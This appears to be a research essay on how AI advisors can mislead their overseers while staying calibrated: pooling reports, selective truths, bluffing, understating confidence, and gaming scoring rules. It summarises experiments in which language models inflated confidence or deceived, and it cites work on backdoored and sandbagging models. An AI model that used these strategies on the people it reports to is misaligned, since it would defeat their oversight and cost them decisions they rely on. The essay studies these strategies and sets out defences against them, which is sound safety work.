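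People may also lose the one advantage that has helped them in earlier experiments, which is knowing things the AI does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The gains may have come partly from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't, which would stop helping if the chatbot knew everything they did.

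## How a calibrated advisor can still steer its overseers

Suppose the company behind the repair advisor earns a fee for every repair the board approves, and has trained the advisor to win as many approvals as it can. The board takes each report at face value and approves a repair when the reported probability is 0.6 or above. An auditor checks the reports against the results, and the company would lose its contract if the reports were miscalibrated. The advisor can stay calibrated and still win 50% more approvals than an honest advisor would, leaving the board no better off than with no advisor.

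### Seventy-five approvals

As before, half of the repairs have a 0.8 chance of working and half have a 0.2 chance, and only the advisor can tell them apart. It now reports 0.6 for every repair in the better half and for a random half of the worse ones, and 0.2 for the rest. The table covers 100 proposals.

| Report | Better repairs | Worse repairs | Repairs that would work | Success rate | Board's total gain |
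|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 45/75 = 0.6 | 45 × 4 − 30 × 6 = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 5/25 = 0.2 | 0 (refused) |

Both reported confidence levels match the actual success rates, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated. Approvals rise from 50 to 75, and the board's average gain per proposal falls from 1.0 to 0.

The board's decisions still depend on the quality of the advice, since the board approves 45 of the 50 repairs that would work (*a* = 0.9) and 30 of the 50 that would fail (*b* = 0.6). But its losses on the bad repairs cancel its gains on the good ones, so a board can approve good advice more often than bad and still gain nothing from its oversight.

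The advisor has pooled as many worse repairs as it can. If they make up a share *x* of all proposals, the success rate at the higher report is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2*x*) / (0.5 + *x*),

which is at least 0.6 only while *x* is 0.25 or less. Beyond that, either the report is too high and the auditor notices, or the advisor lowers it and the board refuses.

The board in this example approves when it is indifferent. If it required a small expected gain, the advisor could report 0.61 and pool about 23 of the worse repairs instead of 25. The board would then gain about 0.07 per proposal.

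### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

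The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows why he designed it this way, and she knows that a result pointing to guilt is right half the time. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

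The only limit a rational judge's beliefs place on the prosecutor is that the judge's probability of guilt after the investigation must average out to her probability before it. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. For the board, the corresponding sum is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The board's beliefs must also stay between 0.2 and 0.8, because the advisor's own probability for a repair never falls outside that range.

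Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best strategy with a graph. Plot the board's probability of success along the bottom and the share of repairs it approves up the side. The graph is flat at 0 until the probability reaches 0.6, where it jumps to 1. By mixing two reports, the advisor can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 1) has a height of

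(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75

above the board's starting probability of 0.5, and no other line is higher there. This gives the 75% approval rate directly.

The advisor's best strategy depends on what the board would do without it. If a failed repair cost only 2, the threshold would be 1/3 and the board would approve every repair by default. The advisor would then report 0.5 for every repair, because more information could only lose it approvals. The board would lose the 0.4 per proposal that honest reports would add.

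### Why calibration tests allow pooling

The prosecutor's strategy works because the law binds him to it. Without that duty, he would claim that every defendant was guilty, and the judge would stop listening. A calibration test can bind a forecaster in the same way.

Jain and Perchet prove this for a forecaster who knows the true chances and must pass a calibration test over a long series of days, assuming the weather follows the same statistical pattern throughout. The forecaster then passes exactly when its forecasts are a coarsened version of the truthful ones. If it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, the true chances on those days must average 60%, so the forecaster has merged days with different chances and announced the average. Any forecaster who merges days and announces the correct average will also pass. The forecaster's best long-run payoff is therefore the full payoff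 from Bayesian persuasion.

In their ten-day rain example, the honest and the blurred forecaster both pass.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Honest | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Blurred | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Blurred | 40% | 5 | 2 |

A farmer who harvests only when the chance of rain is 30% or less would harvest on five days with the honest forecasts and never with the blurred ones. A forecaster who wanted the crop left in the fields could therefore get that result by blurring the forecasts, while staying calibrated.

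Harsher penalties for miscalibration do not stop an advisor from steering. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that wants customers to buy and is penalized when its stated probabilities are wrong. Customers see the forecasts but not the algorithm. As the penalty rises, the platform's best achievable payoff rises too, because customers have more reason to believe it. With a high enough penalty, the platform does as well as if it could commit to a strategy in advance, like the prosecutor. It gives the same forecast for different cases, so customers do not learn everything it knows.

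Guo and Shmaya contrast this with earlier models in which the sender has to name the true state and can avoid the penalty for lying only by revealing everything. A sender who may state a probability can be vague and still truthful.

Outsiders can test an advisor's calibration without access to its algorithm. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 homes that the property site Redfin had labelled "hot", which meant each had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. An audit like this can catch an inflated label, but it would not reveal that a site had grouped homes with excellent prospects and homes with poor ones to reach an accurate 70%.

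Real tests also have to tolerate some error, and the advisor can exploit that tolerance. If the auditor accepts reports that are off by 0.1, the advisor can report 0.6 for every repair, although only half of them work. The board would then approve everything and lose an average of 1 per proposal, which is worse than ignoring the advisor. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) shows that choosing the most persuasive forecasts under a fixed limit on calibration error is equivalent to persuading someone who updates her beliefs with a limited bias, so a lenient test gives the advisor the same opportunities as a board with that bias.

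### What protection remains

If the reports are exactly calibrated, the board cannot do worse by following them than by ignoring them. This no-regret guarantee covers refusing every repair, which is worth 0, so following the reports is worth at least 0. With the pooling advisor, it is worth exactly 0.

Tang and colleagues show that an advisor can achieve this without either side needing to know how often each kind of case occurs, which the classic theory assumes both know. The advisor learns from past cases, and the board follows its reports. Their algorithm runs a game between two players over many rounds. One player chooses the predictor that best serves the advisor, and the other finds the worst violation of decision calibration and penalises it. A random mixture of the chosen predictors serves the advisor almost as well as the best strategy of a fully informed persuader restricted to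 the same kinds of predictor.

A perfectly decision-calibrated advisor with one overseer could provably switch to fully calibrated reports without losing any influence. The board therefore gains no protection from steering by demanding full calibration, although full calibration would still make it safer if its costs changed unexpectedly.

Tang and colleagues have benign uses in mind. A government might word its regional forecasts so that farmers plant a variety of crops, or a power company might issue forecasts that encourage people to save electricity. The farmers would not regret following the forecasts, but the board that gains nothing from its advisor has no regret either. An absence of regret is therefore weak evidence of whose interests the forecasts serve.

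An overseer with many questions may fare somewhat better. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI that wants a person to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible, while she wants to answer correctly. In the courtroom example, a judge might have ten defendants, each with a 30% chance of being guilty. If she acquits them all, she gets 7 verdicts right on average. Yachbes and Tardos prove that advice from an AI pursuing its own best strategy can raise her average to at most 8.5, halfway to a perfect score.

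If the ten cases are unrelated, her score stays at 7, because the AI can pool each case separately. When the cases are linked, evidence about one defendant also changes her beliefs about others, so the AI may not be able to keep her at the point of indifference on all of them. Her score is never more than 1.5 times what she could get alone. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-question example in which the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the highest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 1.5.

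### Choosing which true things to report

An advisor that explains its advice has further ways to steer the board, since it can choose among true statements. Suppose engineers run five tests on a valve. A sound valve passes each test with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and the board considers the two equally likely. This valve passes three tests and fails two, so the odds that it is sound are

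(0.8/0.4)³ × (0.2/0.6)² = 8/9,

which is a probability of about 0.47. If the advisor mentions only the three passes and the board assumes that these were the only tests, it will calculate odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. Everything the advisor told it was true.

A board that knows there were five tests can ask about the other two. It can also ask for the advisor's own probability, and from a calibrated answer of 0.47 it could infer that something was missing. On unfamiliar questions, though, the board may not know which tests exist. The advisor can also choose which forecasts to share. It might volunteer a calibrated 0.9 probability that a repair will restore the pressure but omit its 0.4 probability that the repair will last the winter.

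*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in a formal version of AI debate. In the paper's example, an AI debating whether a bridge is unsafe wants people to blame neglected maintenance. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using mainly evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but she also comes to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame, which nobody asked her to examine.

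Holland and colleagues prove that small biases, each too slight to affect who wins the debate, can convey substantial information over many rounds. They propose letting the opponent challenge a bias that persists over several rounds, as well as a single inaccurate step. This leaves less room for bias, but it gives the judge more to check and works only against biases that keep pointing in the same direction. Their theorems cover how much the debate reveals about the hidden question, but not how far it changes human judges' minds.

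### Scoring resolution and varying the stakes

An auditor who measures resolution as well as calibration can detect a cost of pooling. The pooling advisor's resolution is

0.75 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.03,

compared with 0.09 for the honest advisor, and its Brier score is 0.22 instead of 0.16. But the board cannot know what score to demand, and 0.22 could equally come from an honest advisor that finds these repairs hard to predict. The auditor has better grounds for suspicion if the same advisor used to score 0.16 on similar repairs.

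The pattern of the reports may be more revealing. Three-quarters of them are exactly 0.6, the lowest number the board will accept, and an honest advisor would have no reason to favour that number. The advisor could disguise the pattern by spreading its higher reports evenly between 0.6 and 0.7, but it could then win only about 67 approvals instead of 75, and the board would gain about 0.33 per proposal.

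The board could also tell the advisor different stakes and see whether its reports change. The chance that a valve will hold does not depend on what its failure would cost the board, so honest reports should stay the same. A pooling advisor would report 0.5 for every repair if it believed a failure cost 2, and 0.6 or 0.2 if it believed a failure cost 6. This test works only if the advisor cannot find out the real stakes some other way.

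A board can defend itself better if it can commit to a rule in advance. If it refuses everything rated below 0.8, the advisor can get approvals only by separating the better half from the rest, and the board gains its full 1.0 per proposal. But the board has to know that a calibrated advisor can rate some repairs at 0.8. If the better repairs had only a 0.75 chance of working, the board would refuse them all and miss an average gain of 0.75 per proposal. To keep to its rule, the board would also have to refuse repairs rated at 0.7, which by its own figures are worth approving.

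### Comparing several advisors

A second advisor can help even if it also wants approvals. Suppose each advisor independently picks a random half of the worse repairs to report at 0.6. The board approves only when both report 0.6, so it approves the 50 better repairs and, on average, 12.5 of the worse ones. Of the approved repairs, 68% work, and the board gains 0.5 per proposal.

The advisors could adapt to the comparison. If each pooled about 71% of the worse repairs and reported 0.55, both would still be calibrated, and repairs that both advisors reported at 0.55 would work 60% of the time. The board would again gain nothing. Two copies of the same model might not need to adapt, because they could pool the same repairs from the start.

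Advisors with opposing interests are more useful. An advisor that wanted refusals would gain by pointing out the 25 worse repairs hidden among the approvals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI prefers good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's own.

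In general, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted combination of the advisors' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff:

user's payoff ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c*,

where no weight *w* is negative and *c* is a constant. They prove that if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to her best decision, she also reaches it in every equilibrium among the competing advisors. An equilibrium is a situation in which no advisor can do better by changing its strategy alone. They tested the condition with survey data and found that weighted mixtures of language models' opinions matched people's opinions better than any single model did on a wide range of questions.

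The condition fails if every advisor cares only about approvals, because no mixture of such goals gives any weight to whether the repairs work. Disagreement between models does not help much if their developers all earn money the same way. Even when the condition holds, the advisors may not reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a result that finding an equilibrium among several competing senders is computationally hard in general.

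Collina and colleagues also consider a user who tries out each advisor and then contracts with the best one. The advisors compete to be useful to her, and she does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users and finds that competition can force providers to reveal full information even when they deal with each user privately. But to choose the best advisor, a user must measure how well each one serves her, which requires outcomes she may never see when she can't check the answers.

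### Calibration within groups the board can see

Requiring calibration within groups prevents pooling if the board can see what distinguishes the better repairs from the worse ones, such as whether they are to pumps or valves. If only the advisor can detect the difference, such as a hairline crack, the pooled reports still pass the calibration test within every group the board can define.

Most visible features lie between these extremes. Suppose half of the proposals concern new equipment, of which 70% belongs to the better half, and the other half concern old equipment, of which 30% does. The advisor has to be calibrated for each age group:

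- For new equipment, the average chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The advisor reports 0.62 for all of it, and the board approves everything and gains 0.2 per proposal.
- For old equipment, the advisor reports 0.6 for the better 30% and for another 15% from the worse repairs. The board approves 45% of these proposals and gains nothing.

The approval rate falls only from 75% to 72.5%, and the board gains an average of 0.1 per proposal. It could have gained the same 0.1 without an advisor, by approving all repairs to new equipment and refusing the rest. Calibration within visible groups therefore preserves the value of the board's own information, but it does not make the advisor share what only it knows. This protection shrinks as the gap between the advisor's knowledge and the board's widens.

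The board could go further and require calibrated reports of second-order uncertainty. An advisor that claimed to know that every pooled repair had a 0.6 chance of working would fail an audit based on pairs of repairs with the same underlying chance. If its claim were true, both repairs would work in 36% of pairs, but they would actually work in (2/3) × 0.64 + (1/3) × 0.04 = 44% of them. The advisor could still pass by pretending not to know each repair's chance and reporting that it is 0.8 with probability 2/3 and 0.2 with probability 1/3.

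From that report, the board would at least learn that there was something to find out. If a test costing 0.5 could reveal the true chance, the board would gain (2/3) × 2 − 0.5, or about 0.83, on each pooled repair, and about 0.63 per proposal overall. The advisor would win only 50 approvals, so it would gain nothing by pooling. Without such a test, the board cannot distinguish an advisor that is hiding what it knows from one that is unsure.

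## When an advisor gains by misstating its confidence

The pooling advisor stays calibrated only because an auditor compares its reports with results. Without the audit, it could report 0.8 for repairs whose chance of working it has correctly estimated at 0.2. A board that believed these reports would approve every repair.

### Ignorance and misreporting

Suppose the advisor reports 0.8 for every repair and only half of them work. The board's records don't show whether the advisor couldn't tell the repairs apart and wrongly believed that each had a 0.8 chance of working, or knew exactly which ones had a 0.2 chance and reported 0.8 anyway.

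The board should care whether the advisor is ignorant or misreporting. If it is ignorant, the board can read its 0.8 as 0.5 and can learn nothing more from it without further training. If it is misreporting, it has information worth 1.0 per proposal to the board and no reason to share it. It may also change its reports once the board starts discounting them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) likewise calls for separating reliability failures from strategic deception, and notes that an agent can also influence people without saying anything false.

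One way to tell an ignorant advisor from one that misreports its confidence is to change what the advisor gains while leaving the repairs the same. An ignorant advisor's stated confidence should not change. If stated confidence rises when the advisor starts earning a fee for each approval, the advisor is probably misreporting.

### How much costless talk can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The more their interests diverge, the less the receiver can learn from the messages.

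*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with exact numbers. Suppose each repair deserves some share of a budget, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the advisor knows the share. The board wants to fund exactly that share, while the advisor wants *d* more. If the board believed the advisor's exact figures, the advisor would add *d* to each one. The board would learn to subtract *d*, and the advisor would then have a reason to add more.

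An advisor that would misstate an exact figure can still report a range truthfully. If *d* is 0.12, the advisor can truthfully say whether the share is above or below 0.26. The board funds the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 for "below" and 0.63 for "above". An advisor that sees a share of exactly 0.26 would like the board to fund 0.38, which is 0.25 from each midpoint. It prefers to say "below" if the share is smaller and "above" if it is larger, so it has no reason to lie. Each range must be 4*d* wider than the one beneath it, which limits the number of ranges.

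| How much more the advisor wants (*d*) | Most ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (its reports convey nothing) |

An advisor that earns a fee for every approval is an extreme case, because it will send whichever report wins approval, whatever the truth is. A board that understands this learns nothing from its reports and refuses every repair. The advisor then wins no approvals, although an honest advisor that the board believed would have won 50 out of 100.

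*Verification Required* (2026) describes experiments in which language models played both sender and receiver in a persuasion game. When senders could lie without penalty, they fabricated and exaggerated much more. Disclosure rules largely stopped the fabrication, but the senders then left out unfavorable facts. The receivers became more pessimistic as the information became less credible.

### A fee for every delegated task

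An advisor that deals with the same overseer repeatedly has a reputation to lose, which might keep it honest. *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, tests this idea in a model with an AI advisor and a user. Each round has four steps:

1. The advisor privately learns whether a task is easy, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance.
2. It reports either 0.85 or 0.15.
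3. The user delegates the task to the advisor or does it herself.
4. If she delegated the task, she sees whether the advisor succeeded. Otherwise she learns nothing about how it would have done.

A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She always succeeds when she does it herself, but the effort reduces her gain by 0.5. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.1 even if the advisor fails. She should therefore delegate only if the advisor's chance of success is above 0.6, the same threshold as the board's. The advisor earns only the fee.

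The user doesn't know whether the advisor is honest or strategic. An honest advisor always reports the true chance, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. She also doesn't know how able the advisor is. An able advisor finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%.

Suppose the user believes that every report is honest. She will take a report of 0.85 to mean that the task was easy, and she will blame a failure on bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic advisor with a hard task can therefore report 0.85, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. The false report even makes it look more able, because able advisors get more easy tasks. If she first thought the advisor had a 50% chance of being able, the report raises her estimate to 80%. So honest reporting is not an equilibrium, since an advisor gains by lying when the user believes every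 report.

### When the advisor inflates

The game lasts two rounds. In the second, a strategic advisor has no reputation left to protect, so it reports 0.85 for every task if the user acts on such reports. She expects this but may delegate anyway. If half of all advisors are honest and half are able, two-thirds of the tasks reported at 0.85 are easy, and their average chance of success is

2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.62,

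which is just above her threshold. If only 30% of advisors were honest, the average would be about 0.56, and she would do every task herself.

In the first round, the advisor weighs the fee now against the fee later. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. When half of advisors are honest and half are able, and every strategic advisor bluffs, a single failure is enough to lose the user's trust. A bluff on a hard task wins the first fee for certain but has a 0.85 chance of losing the second, so it pays if

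*w* > 0.85(1 − *w*),

or when *w* is above about 0.46.

A more patient advisor bluffs less often but does not stop. If no strategic advisor bluffed, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty. An advisor with a reputation strong enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. Overseers therefore cannot rely on a long record of good behavior to keep an advisor honest, because the trust it has earned also protects it when it lies.

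### A language model in the advisor's role

Arghal and colleagues put the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the advisor's role. They told the model it was strategic and capable, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. They also gave it the true chance of success for each task, so a wrong report could not be due to ignorance. They collected about 4,000 reports in 100 situations, varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee.

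The model reported 0.85 confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, even though it had information that it would probably fail the hard ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where theory predicts it should always bluff. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that she would delegate after a high report, even in situations where she was certain to.

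The rate ranged from 56% to 86% across the five prompts the researchers report. The 56% came from a prompt that made the model work out its expected payoffs before reporting. We can infer little from these rates about how often models misreport without instructions to maximize a payoff, but they show that a model that has the right probability won't necessarily report it.

In another test, the model judged its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question twice, once when asked plainly and once as part of the game.

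| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, mostly because its answers got worse. Stated confidence rose by only 0.035, while accuracy fell by 0.061, and the researchers could not establish why. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well, which is better evidence of misreporting. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0. Using past results to correct the reports would not restore the lost distinctions.

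### What the user loses

Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common and the advisor bluffs as often as gpt-oss-120b did. Tasks reported at 0.85 confidence would then succeed only 59.6% of the time, just below the user's threshold.

| Situation | User's average gain per task |
|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.500 |
| Honest advisor | 0.625 |
| Bluffing advisor, user takes reports at face value | 0.497 |
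| Bluffing advisor, user knows how often it bluffs | 0.500 |

A user who knows how often the advisor bluffs does every task herself, because she still cannot tell which of its high reports are bluffs. She avoids a small loss but misses the gain of 0.125 that an honest advisor would have brought her.

Arghal and colleagues make this calculation across all 100 situations, with a mix of honest and strategic advisors. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains that honest reports would bring. No user could recover 71% of that loss, or about 48% of the possible gains, because the reports no longer contain the necessary information. A user could recover the rest of the loss, about 20% of the possible gains, if she knew how strategic advisors report and was right about how many advisors are honest and able.

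Greater ability reduces the damage but does not remove it. If every advisor is strategic and none is able, a trusting user loses 562% of the possible gains, so she would be far better off without an advisor. If every advisor is able, she loses 36%. She breaks even when about 64% are able. When more than about 73% are able, she does better than a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates the advisors' ability, because that user turns down too much good help.

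These percentages are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that every strategic advisor would bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. The user is a formula that maximizes its gain one round at a time. A person thinking ahead might delegate a few doubtful tasks to test the advisor, which would make bluffing riskier. The calculation also assumes that less able advisors bluff as often as able ones. In 20 of the situations, the researchers told the model that it was less able, and it bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

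### Reporting too little confidence

An advisor can also understate its confidence to avoid scrutiny. If the board refuses a repair because the advisor reported a confidence of 0.2, nobody finds out whether the repair would have worked. An advisor worried about its reputation may therefore prefer advice that leads to inaction. Arghal and colleagues cite a model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert who cares only about reputation slants his advice toward inaction.

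Understating confidence rarely benefits the advisor in the Confidence Game, because the advisor gives up a fee each time the user keeps a task. It can help only if a low report makes the user at least as confident in the advisor as a high one would. This requires strategic advisors to outnumber honest ones and to distort their reports so much that a low report no longer suggests a hard task. The experiment could not test this prediction, because the model understated its confidence on fewer than 2% of easy tasks.

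An advisor that earns nothing from approvals might have more reason to understate its confidence, for example if it wants people to underestimate what it can do. Arghal and colleagues cite research showing that models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities when prompted or trained to.

The board could detect understatement by approving a random sample of the repairs it would otherwise refuse, where that is safe. If repairs that the advisor gave a 20% chance of working succeeded 80% of the time, the board would know that the advisor's estimates were too low, but not whether the advisor was ignorant or hiding what it knew.

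### Confidence in deceptive answers

The examples so far have involved misleading confidence reports. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) instead studies models that give misleading answers. After each answer, the researchers ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct, which they call belief, and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

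The researchers instructed three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, to give false answers. Average belief in the deceptive answers was at most about 0.12, while commitment was between about 0.2 and 0.5. Asking for maximum certainty as well raised Qwen's commitment to 0.85 on one set of questions, but its belief stayed at 0.05.

Models also deceived without being told to, in scenarios that pressured them or gave them conflicting motives. For Qwen and GLM, commitment was on average higher than belief in the deceptive answers and lower than belief in the other answers. A second AI model classified answers as deceptive or not, and its classifications agreed well but not perfectly with those of human judges.

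Readers respond to how convincing an answer is. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. The answers also differed in wording and content, so commitment may not be the cause. Still, an overseer should ask for the probability that an answer is true, because an advisor's willingness to defend it may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

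Low belief was a fairly good warning sign of deception. In the scenarios without instructions to deceive, it separated Qwen's deceptive answers from its others with an AUROC of 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.86 on another. For GLM, the figures were 0.72 and 0.83. Belief usually stayed low when the researchers showed the model its answer again in a new conversation, so the original instructions do not fully explain the low belief.

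But the method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared. For two of these models, the average belief in their false answers was 0.84 and 0.87. Their reports look more like ignorance than misreporting, as if training had changed what the models took to be true.

Relying on this method would also change the conditions under which it worked. The models in the experiment gained nothing by reporting a high belief. If the board approved repairs based on reported belief, an advisor that gained from approvals would have the same reason to overstate its belief as in the Confidence Game. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate these reports.

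### Does the advisor need a lasting aim?

A skeptic could object that today's models have no lasting goal that would lead them to steer anyone. The model in the Confidence Game had a goal because the researchers gave it one. An ordinary chatbot does not collect fees or plan how to keep a user's trust until the next conversation.

The budget game of Hasani Balyani and colleagues gives this objection some support. They put eight models in the advisor's role and told them how much more than the true share they wanted. The models mostly reported the true share plus that amount, so anyone who knew the amount could subtract it and recover the truth. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the models scored about 0.82 when *d* was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

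The four reasoning models could play more strategically, but they did so only when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, they named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the size of *d*. The other models almost never did.

Even so, the simple exaggeration would work on a trusting board. If the board funds whatever share the advisor names, the advisor can name the share it wants and get it.

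Training could also make an advisor exaggerate without giving it a goal. Suppose a company tries two versions of the repair advisor for a month. One is honest, and the board approves 50 of every 100 repairs it proposes. The other reports a confidence of at least 0.6 for every repair, and the board approves all of them because it has not yet seen enough failures to grow suspicious. If the company keeps the version with more approvals, it will keep the one that exaggerates, even if nobody wanted to mislead the board. Training on approval or revenue repeats this kind of selection in many small steps.

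There is evidence that training can have such effects. *The Confidence Game* cites work by Marcus Williams and colleagues, who found that manipulation emerged when they optimized language models for user feedback. It also cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward models also tend to favor confident answers. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer unethical choices, using examples that contained no confidence reports. When it had no instruction to deceive, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 on two benchmarks, while its belief barely changed.

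None of these results directly shows that training for fees or approvals makes a model report probabilities it knows are wrong. The objection is therefore reasonable as a description of current models, but it does little to justify a company training an advisor on approvals and trusting its reports. Adding a reward for accuracy may not be enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that an agent rewarded for both accuracy and approval can still gain by distorting its reports.

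An advisor without a lasting aim would be easier to correct if it exaggerated by the same amount every month, whereas a strategic advisor might respond to the correction by exaggerating more. But the board can't correct either advisor on questions whose outcomes it never sees, so a habit left over from training could mislead the board as badly as a deliberate lie.

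## Making honest reports the advisor's best policy

Suppose the board stops paying the advisor for approvals and pays it for accuracy instead. The advisor gets a fixed fee for each repair, minus a penalty equal to its Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p* and the advisor reports *q*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on the report, so the advisor does best by reporting *q* = *p*, which makes the first term zero. For a repair with a 0.2 chance of working, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.52 for a report of 0.8.

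This proof treats *p* as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes John McCarthy's 1956 statement of the assumption: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". An advisor breaks this assumption if its report affects what happens. It can then gain by reducing the second term, which is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. An accurate advisor therefore has a reason to make outcomes more predictable, even if that makes them worse.

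### Two ways to fix a burst pipe

Suppose a pipe has burst and the board must choose between a clamp, which has a 0.5 chance of stopping the leak, and a weld, which has a 0.1 chance. The board picks whichever option the advisor reports as more likely to work, then scores the advisor on that option alone.

| Reports | Board chooses | Chance of stopping the leak | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
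| Clamp 0.5, weld 0.1 | Clamp | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Clamp 0.05, weld 0.1 | Weld | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The advisor improves its score by understating the chance that the better option will work. A calibration audit would not detect this, because welds reported at 0.1 work 10% of the time and nobody learns what the clamps would have done. *Information elicitation for decision making* describes the same problem in choosing between television shows, where only one can air in a slot and nobody sees how many viewers the other would have had.

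The burst pipe is a variant of an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010). They prove that if the decision maker always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives the expert the right incentives. They also construct an asymmetric rule that does.

For the burst pipe, one such rule is Damani and colleagues' reward, which gives a point for success and subtracts the Brier penalty. An honest report then earns 0.25 on average for the clamp and 0.01 for the weld, so the advisor does better if the board chooses the clamp. But the advisor now has a stake in the outcome, and the board has to define success correctly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that rewarding an expert for good outcomes requires the decision maker to specify her values. This approach can also fail if the outcome changes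 those values or her ability to report honestly.

The ordinary choice between approving and refusing a repair creates another bad incentive. If the board refuses a repair, there is no outcome to score, so the advisor receives no penalty. An honest report of 0.8 leads to approval and an average penalty of 0.16, while a report of 0.5 leads to refusal and no penalty. An advisor that only minimizes its penalty would therefore get the board to refuse every repair.

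Advisors do not always find these strategies. In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most agents learned to report honestly even though the decision maker always took the best-looking option. Others learned to understate selectively, much as Othman and Sandholm would expect. A more capable advisor would presumably be more likely to find a lie that benefits it.

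### Occasional random choices

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, offer a remedy in which the decision maker takes every option with some probability. Suppose the board takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It then divides each penalty by the probability with which it chose that option, so a penalty on the less likely option counts 20 times as much. On average, each option now contributes its full penalty however rarely the board takes it:

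0.05 × (penalty / 0.05) = penalty.

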